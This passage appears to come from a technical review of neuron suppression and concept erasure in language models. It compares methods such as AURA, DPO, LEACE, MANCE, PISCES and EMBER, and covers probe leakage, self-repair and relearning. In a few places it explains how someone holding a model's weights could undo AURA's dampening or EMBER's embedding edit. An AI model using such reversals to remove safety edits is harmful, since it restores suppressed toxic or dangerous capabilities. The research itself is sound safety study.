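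The model refused 0.2% of requests with the intervention and 0.6% without it, so refusals do not explain this result. With a competing method, which checks each answer and replaces the image with a caption if the answer is unsafe, the model refused in 41% of cases. The intervention lowered the model's score on a general test of image understanding from 25.1 to 23.4, and human ratings of its fluency from 7.2 to 6.9 out of 10.

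Wang and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the same rule and model, but calculated the factors from text alone. The share of harmful answers on the 313 test questions was 6%, the same as with factors from image-text examples. But 161 of the answers were shorter than 50 tokens, compared with 3 with the image-text factors, and the model kept only 78.7% of its original score on the general test, compared with 92.9%.

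### Toxicity outside the toxic neurons

Suppressing the neurons most associated with toxicity can only work to the extent that toxicity depends on them. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) measured this dependence indirectly in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* by studying direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of texts to make the better text of each pair more probable relative to the worse one. Earlier work had concluded that DPO reduces toxicity mainly by dampening a few toxic neurons.

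Yang and colleagues defined a neuron as an intermediate value in the feed-forward network together with the vector it adds to the hidden state. They trained a probe to recognise toxicity and selected the 256 neurons whose vectors pointed most strongly in the probe's toxic direction. They then set only these neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO. The table shows how the toxicity of the generated text changed.

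| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |

Suppression could achieve higher percentages than these, since DPO changes activations only slightly and zeroing the same 256 neurons would have been a much stronger intervention. The experiment shows that DPO works mostly through other neurons, but it doesn't show that the toxic neurons are unimportant.

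The remaining neurons help to show what dampening can't do. A neuron's effect on toxicity depends on the direction of its vector and on the sign of its activation:

| Neuron's vector | Activation | Neuron's effect on toxicity | Effect of dampening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic direction | Positive | Raises it | Lowers toxicity |
| Toxic direction | Negative | Lowers it | Raises toxicity |
| Opposite direction | Positive | Lowers it | Raises toxicity |
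| Opposite direction | Negative | Raises it | Lowers toxicity |

DPO used all four groups of neurons. In two of them, it strengthened activations that already counteracted toxicity, which masking and dampening cannot do. When Yang and colleagues changed only the neurons in the other two groups, they reproduced 98% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium and just over 60% in Gemma and Mistral, but only 12% in Llama. Dampening could therefore in principle reproduce much of DPO's effect in three of the models. AURA would miss part of it, because it leaves unchanged any neuron whose activation decreases on toxic text.

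Yang and colleagues also built their own intervention, which slightly shifts many neurons according to the direction of each neuron's vector. At its mildest setting, it reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models. However, the generated text overlapped less with the reference text from Wikipedia, so spreading the change over many neurons still caused some damage.

### Half the suppression need not have half the effect

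A dampening factor of 0.5 halves an activation, but its effect on the text can be much smaller or larger than half that of zeroing. Part of the reason is that the final step from scores to probabilities is nonlinear. For example, if s is the log-odds that the next word is an insult, the insult's probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If the chosen neurons contribute a fixed part of s and everything before this step is linear, halving their activations removes half of that contribution, but the probability need not change by half as much as it would with zeroing.

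| s, and the neurons' share of it | Original | Neurons halved | Neurons zeroed | Halving's share of zeroing's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 4, neurons contribute 6 | 98% | 73% | 12% | 29% |
| s = 0, neurons contribute 4 | 50% | 12% | 2% | 79% |

Halving achieves most of what zeroing would when an insult is only one of several likely continuations, but little of it when the context strongly favours the insult. Results on real prompts partly fit this pattern. In Suau and colleagues' experiments, AURA cut Falcon-7B's toxicity by a factor of 3.3 after non-toxic prompts but only 1.4 after toxic ones. The fit is only partial because zeroing was also less effective after toxic prompts, cutting Mistral-7B's toxicity by a factor of 2.2, compared with 7.0 after non-toxic ones.

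The layers between a neuron and the output add further non-linearity. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, measured this effect in Llama-3.2-3B as it translated English words into French. They treated each coordinate of an attention head's output as a neuron. They used gradients to estimate which neurons would raise the score of the correct translation most, then added different amounts to neurons sampled from the top 16. The score did not rise in proportion to the amount added, and the curve relating the two had a different shape for different neurons. Changing some neurons lowered the score despite their high estimated benefit. When they changed two neurons in different layers together, the best amount to add to one depended on the amount added to the other.

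Such interactions make a single strength for all neurons a poor choice. Ernst and colleagues tested 64 neurons per task on 12 tasks and three models. With one common scale for all neurons, average accuracy was between 53% and 74%, depending on the model and type of task. When they repeatedly adjusted which neurons were selected and the strength of each, average accuracy rose to between 86% and 98%. The experiment does not separate the effects of the two adjustments. It also switches tasks on by adding to activations, whereas concept removal reduces them, so it supports individual dampening factors only indirectly. AURA sets such factors, but it calculates each one from how well the neuron detects toxicity, not from the effect of changing the neuron.

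In their experiments on open-ended writing, Ernst and colleagues selected 256 neurons for each of 150 concepts in a larger Gemma model. The same 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of these sets, although the concepts ranged from grammatical patterns to subject matter. At least a quarter of a typical set was therefore made up of neurons that help express many different concepts. Suppressing these neurons would probably affect much more than the target concept.

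A partial effect on a model's word probabilities may not appear in its generated text, depending on how the model picks its words. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, tried to stop four chat models from answering in the wrong language. They ranked neurons by how well each one detected the requested language, took the 1,000 at each end of the ranking, and set them to their median values on text in that language. In one analysis, the model always chose the most probable token. Words in the requested language usually became more probable but often stayed below the top choice, so the answer remained in the wrong language. Similarly, if suppression lowers an unwanted word's probability from 90% to 55%, a model that always chooses the most probable token still produces the word every time, but a model that samples its words at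 random produces it less often.

The overall effect was small and unstable. Xie and colleagues report an average reduction in wrong-language answers of 0.83%, although a plain average of the 48 changes they list is about 2.5 percentage points. Most of that 2.5-point average comes from one model, BLOOMZ, on Japanese, where the share of wrong-language answers fell from 72% to 25% in one task and from 85% to 46% in another. On Indonesian news summaries, the same intervention raised BLOOMZ's share from 13% to 34%. The content of the answers often changed, even when the language did not.

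Tuning the strength can make such interventions much more effective. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) reports that the best amplification factors switched the output to the target language for nearly all the languages tested. The same factors generally worsened performance on tasks in other languages.

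## Tests of whether a suppressed concept is gone

A model that has stopped writing insults may still recognise them, and a little further training may bring them back. "Erased" can therefore mean that the model no longer expresses a concept, that its activations no longer carry information about it, or that nobody can easily restore it. Experiments so far have mostly tested expression. Fereidouni and colleagues, for example, define erasure as removing a concept from the model's internal representation, but they measure accuracy, confidence and perplexity, which all describe the model's output. A researcher has to train a new probe on the activations after the intervention to find out whether they still carry the concept, and fine-tune the altered model and test it again to find out how easily the concept returns.

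### What each rule leaves in the activations

A linear probe gives each text a score based on a layer's activations:

s = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

If an intervention multiplies each activation xⱼ by a fixed factor αⱼ above zero, a new probe can use the weights wⱼ/αⱼ instead:

(wⱼ/αⱼ)(αⱼxⱼ) = wⱼxⱼ

Constant dampening and AURA multiply each unit they suppress by a fixed factor. A new linear probe can divide its weights by these factors and give every text the same score as before. The concept therefore remains as detectable by a linear probe as it was, although very small factors require very large weights, which are harder to learn. Steering with a fixed vector is just as reversible, because the new probe can cancel the shift by adjusting its constant b.

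Dampening can still change the model's behaviour, because the weights of the later layers stay the same. Suppose a unit averages 5 on the target and 2 on other texts, and a later layer responds only to values above 3.5. Halving the unit's values brings the averages to 2.5 and 1, so the later layer almost never responds. But a new classifier with a cut-off of 1.75 separates the texts as well as the cut-off of 3.5 did before the halving.

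Someone with the edited weights can undo AURA's permanent edit, because dampening a neuron doesn't change the AUROC from which AURA calculates its factor. Using toxic and non-toxic sentences similar to those AURA used, they could measure the AUROCs in the first edited layer, calculate the factors, divide them out and move on to the next layer.

Full masking deletes everything a unit carried, but the other units in the layer keep their information. In the earlier example of 100 independent units that each separate two concepts by half a standard deviation, a probe that combines all of them is right 99% of the time. It is still right 96% of the time after a researcher zeroes 50 units, and 79% after they zero 90. Real units are not independent, so these figures only illustrate how slowly redundant information disappears.

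The rules that depend on the activation are harder to judge. The table shows the accuracy, after each intervention, of the best possible classifier that sees only the unit from the earlier comparison of the rules. This unit averages 5 or 3 on the target and 2 on other texts. Half of the texts contain the target, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Rule | Target mean 5 | Target mean 3 |
|---|---|---|
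| No intervention | 93% | 69% |
| Constant dampening or AURA | 93% | 69% |
| APP | 87% | 56% |
| Range masking | 84% | 53% |
| Adaptive dampening | 78% | 65% |
| Full masking or mean replacement | 50% | 50% |

With a target mean of 5, range masking zeroes nearly all of the activations on target texts but less than a third of those on other texts, so a zero is evidence of the concept. If a layer has 100 such units and they vary independently, a target text produces about 99 zeros and any other text about 31. Counting the zeros therefore identifies target texts almost perfectly. With a target mean of 3, a target text produces about 99 zeros and any other text about 93, which is still enough of a difference to classify most texts correctly.

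APP leaves a similar trace in well-separated units, but in overlapping units it destroys information. With a target mean of 3, it turns an activation of 1 into 0.82 and one of 3.8 into 0.81, so no classifier can reliably distinguish the two afterwards.

Range masking and APP therefore leave the most information in the units where they do the least damage. If a unit keeps its usual values on texts about other concepts but takes unusual ones on target texts, its values still distinguish the two. To remove that information, a rule would have to give the unit the same values on target texts as it normally has on other texts. Clamping an SAE feature to −20, as in Farrell and colleagues' unlearning experiments, leaves an even clearer trace, because that value appears on exactly the tokens where the feature was active.

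### Removing directions instead of units

A concept spread over many units can still correspond to a single direction in the space of activations. If v is a vector of length 1 along that direction, this formula removes it:

x′ = x − (v · x)v

Setting one unit to zero is the special case in which v points along that unit's axis. Researchers in this area usually test for the concept with a newly trained probe, which measures information more directly than the tests used in studies of neuron masking.

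INLP trains a linear classifier, removes the direction it uses, and repeats. LEACE calculates a single projection that makes the average activations of the two classes equal, after which a linear probe can do no better than guessing. A non-linear probe may still succeed. For example, if a unit is near 3 or −3 equally often on target texts and near 0 on all others, its averages are equal, but the square of its value still distinguishes the target texts.

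In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) measured how much of this non-linear information survives. Of their 119 test settings, 39 use text, combining 13 language models with three concepts (gender, sycophancy and safety). They edited activations from halfway through each model, then trained a small neural network to recover the concept from the edited activations. Leakage is how far the network's accuracy exceeds that of always guessing the most common label. Damage is the loss of accuracy on a control concept, such as a person's profession when the target is gender.

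The paper's own method, MANCE, also begins with a non-linear probe. It calculates which change to a text's activations would most weaken the probe's prediction. It then finds the most similar unedited activations and keeps only the part of the change that follows the directions in which those neighbours vary. This should keep the edited activations close to values that real texts produce. MANCE repeats this process many times and retrains the probe every eight rounds. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and a second projection that removes the main difference in how the two classes vary.

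The table shows each method's average leakage on text, in percentage points, when damage stays within 1 or 5 points. The number in brackets is how many settings the method met that limit in.

| Method | Damage up to 1 point | Damage up to 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38 of 39) | 18.6 (39) |
| INLP | 14.1 (38) | 13.7 (39) |
| MANCE++ without the neighbour constraint | 5.7 (20) | 10.0 (32) |
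| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (38) |

Leakage without the constraint rises when the limit is looser because each average covers only the settings within the limit, and a looser limit admits harder settings. The comparison suggests that keeping activations close to natural values helps, although the unconstrained version also used one step size for all texts, whereas MANCE++ adjusts the step to each text. The comparison with Obliviator, the strongest competing method, is hard to interpret because Obliviator meets the 1-point limit in 13 settings in one table and in all 39 in another.

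Removing all the information does the most damage when the target and the control are closely related, as gender and profession are in the test data. With a damage limit of 1 point, MANCE++ reduced the gender probe to chance accuracy in only 3 of the 13 models. With a limit of 5 points, it did so in 12.

Avitan and colleagues stress that their probe results don't guarantee that the concept can't be recovered, and that they measured damage only on the control concepts they chose. They tested the edited activations with probes rather than by having the models generate text, so low leakage doesn't show that a model would still write well. None of their baselines masks or dampens selected units, so the results don't show how much information APP or AURA would leave under the same test.

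### Later layers can compensate

Even when a component loses its information completely, later layers can make up for part of the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as the beginning of a sentence about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts, then compared how much the layer had added to the score of the model's top answer with how far that score fell.

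For most prompts and layers, removing a layer lowered the top answer's score by less than the layer had contributed. A later attention layer often contributed more than before. Later feed-forward networks, which tend to lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less. For example, if a layer adds 1 to the score and this causes a later network to subtract 0.7, removing the layer also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. In the middle of the model, these changes together offset about 70% of the loss.

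Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation on ordinary text when they replaced the output of single attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention module. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the replaced output, and the prediction improved. The neurons responsible also varied. For one head in a small model, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so also masking a fixed list of neurons would not stop the compensation.

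Normalisation partly compensates for the suppression even when no later layer responds, because it scales up the hidden state when that state has shrunk. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of an attention head's direct contribution on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

Tests on the last layers of a network, such as the main accuracy tests by Fereidouni et al. and Haider et al., can't show whether later layers would compensate, because few or no later layers remain. A rule that lowers accuracy by 80 points there might lower it much less in the middle of the model. AURA's toxicity results include any such compensation, because Suau et al. changed neurons throughout the model and measured the toxicity of the generated text.

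How much a model compensates for suppressed neurons remains uncertain. The experiments on compensation replaced whole layers or heads, and they measured the score of the next token rather than the presence of a concept. They also don't show whether dampening a unit triggers less compensation than zeroing it. To measure compensation, a researcher could suppress units in a middle layer and run the model twice, once normally and once with the outputs of all later layers held at their original values.

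### Relearning

A model can also recover a concept through further training. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned three small models to label names of people, places and organisations. They ranked the neurons by how much their average activations differed between concepts and set the weights of the top half for place names to zero. They then retrained the models on the same task.

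In DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) fell from 0.937 to 0.034, then recovered to 0.915 after two passes through the training data. The layers that encoded place names also changed. The share of remaining neurons that ranked high for the concept fell from 22% to 9% in the last layer and rose from 14% to 20% two layers earlier. One neuron that had responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian" later responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian".

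This experiment shows that a damaged model can quickly relearn the concept, but not that the concept survived the pruning. The retraining data contained labelled place names, which could have taught the concept from scratch. The pruning was also very imprecise, since an overall score of 0.034 means the model could no longer label people or organisations either. In DistilGPT2, removing random neurons did more harm than removing the selected ones (the score fell to 0.219, compared with 0.385), so the ranking had not found the neurons that model depended on most.

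In a stricter test, the researcher fine-tunes the altered model on text about the concept, after deleting every passage that answers a test question. If the model can then answer those questions again, it must have kept the knowledge in some form, because the new text didn't supply it.

### Editing weights and embeddings

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik et al., 2025) applies this stricter test to PISCES, a method that builds SAE suppression into the model's weights. The rows of W₂ are the vectors that a feed-forward network's neurons add to the hidden state. PISCES runs these vectors through an SAE trained on the network's outputs to find the ones that contain features of the target concept. It sets those features to negative values, rebuilds the vectors, and puts them back into the model, which then doesn't need the SAE.

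The test covered 11 erased concepts, including Harry Potter, guns and baseball, with 50 open questions about each. The table shows, in order, accuracy on the target concept, on similar topics, and on the target again after later fine-tuning, each as a percentage of the original model's accuracy. ELM and RMU fine-tune the model to erase a concept, while MEMIT edits individual facts in the weights.

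| Method | Gemma-2-2B: target | Similar topics | Target after relearning | Llama-3.1-8B: target | Similar topics | Target after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 52.1 | 24.5 | 58.7 | 100.8 |
| ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 85.4 | 21.2 | 71.1 | 103.1 |
| RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 79.4 | 8.3 | 86.7 | 93.2 |
| PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 51.5 | 7.7 | 87.6 | 65.4 |

On Llama, RMU and PISCES look almost equally good before fine-tuning. Afterward, the RMU model regains nearly all its original accuracy, while the PISCES model regains about two thirds. On Gemma, MEMIT seems to resist relearning as well as PISCES does. However, MEMIT had already ruined the model's knowledge of similar topics and halved its score for coherent answers, so the fine-tuning may have failed simply because the model was damaged. Readers therefore need the damage scores to interpret a relearning result.

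The form of the question also affects how complete an erasure looks. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) tested 18 concepts with both open and multiple-choice questions. After RMU, Gemma correctly answered 7.3% of the open questions and 43.4% of the multiple-choice questions. If it guessed whenever it didn't know, it knew about 25% of the multiple-choice answers. The researchers left PISCES out of their main comparison because it mainly suppresses open-ended answers and works poorly on multiple-choice questions.

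Low scores on multiple-choice and open questions don't show that the knowledge is gone. After RMU, Llama scored 22.8% on multiple-choice questions, slightly below chance (25%), and 4.2% on open questions. Fine-tuning on a few paragraphs about the concept brought multiple-choice accuracy back to 70%, compared with 84.4% in the original model.

Suslik and colleagues attribute part of this recovery to the embeddings, the vectors that tokens have when they enter the first layer. Most erasure methods change only the feed-forward networks, so the embedding of "Hogwarts" still links it to "wand". Their method, EMBER, splits the embeddings into shared components, identifies those that belong to the target concept, and subtracts them from the embeddings of at most 0.14% of the tokens in the vocabulary for each concept.

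Adding EMBER to RMU reduced Llama's accuracy after relearning from 70% to 47%. Adding it to CRISP, the SAE-based fine-tuning method, reduced it from 76% to 52%. EMBER combined with another weight edit gave the lowest accuracy on Llama, 35%. With the same combination, Gemma regained only 6 points, but it had started from 37.7%, so its final accuracy was no lower than with CRISP and EMBER.

A control experiment compared different ways of changing the embeddings of the same tokens. On Llama, EMBER alone lowered multiple-choice accuracy to 45.8%, while replacing the whole embedding with the vocabulary average lowered it only to 69.6%, and adding random noise lowered it to 76.9%. Removing part of a vector can therefore reduce accuracy more than replacing all of it. But EMBER's strength is adjustable, and it often subtracts more than the full concept component, which pushes the embedding in the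 opposite direction.

EMBER's side effects were strongest for words closely tied to the target. After the researchers erased Valentine's Day from Llama with the combined method, the model could still describe the scent of a rose, but it repeated itself when asked for a romantic film. After they erased Harry Potter from Gemma, the model could still describe Prince Harry. Gemma normally uses the same matrix for its embeddings and its word scores. EMBER changes only the copy used for the embeddings, so someone with access to the weights could undo the edit by replacing that copy with the unchanged one.

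### When complete removal is unnecessary

Many uses of suppression don't require the concept to disappear from the model. Farrell and colleagues considered clamping useful mainly for models that people can reach only through a company's interface, and the same reasoning applies to AURA. Users of such a chatbot care whether it writes insults, not what a probe could find in its activations. But when a company releases the weights of a model that contains knowledge about dangerous pathogens, the suppression must resist relearning.

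Other experiments aim to find out what a unit does. Haider and colleagues suppressed a range of a neuron's values, and the model stopped recognising sports stories. This is evidence that the unmodified later layers use those values, and it isn't contradicted if a retrained probe can still find the concept elsewhere.

Compensation is a more serious problem for such experiments, because a unit that matters a great deal may seem unimportant when a researcher removes it. Rushing and Nanda argue that this problem is often limited, because researchers mostly want to know which components matter, not the exact size of each effect. They add that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even after partial compensation. The argument fails when later layers compensate completely, and it is weak for components of moderate importance, because uneven compensation can change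 which ones a researcher includes.
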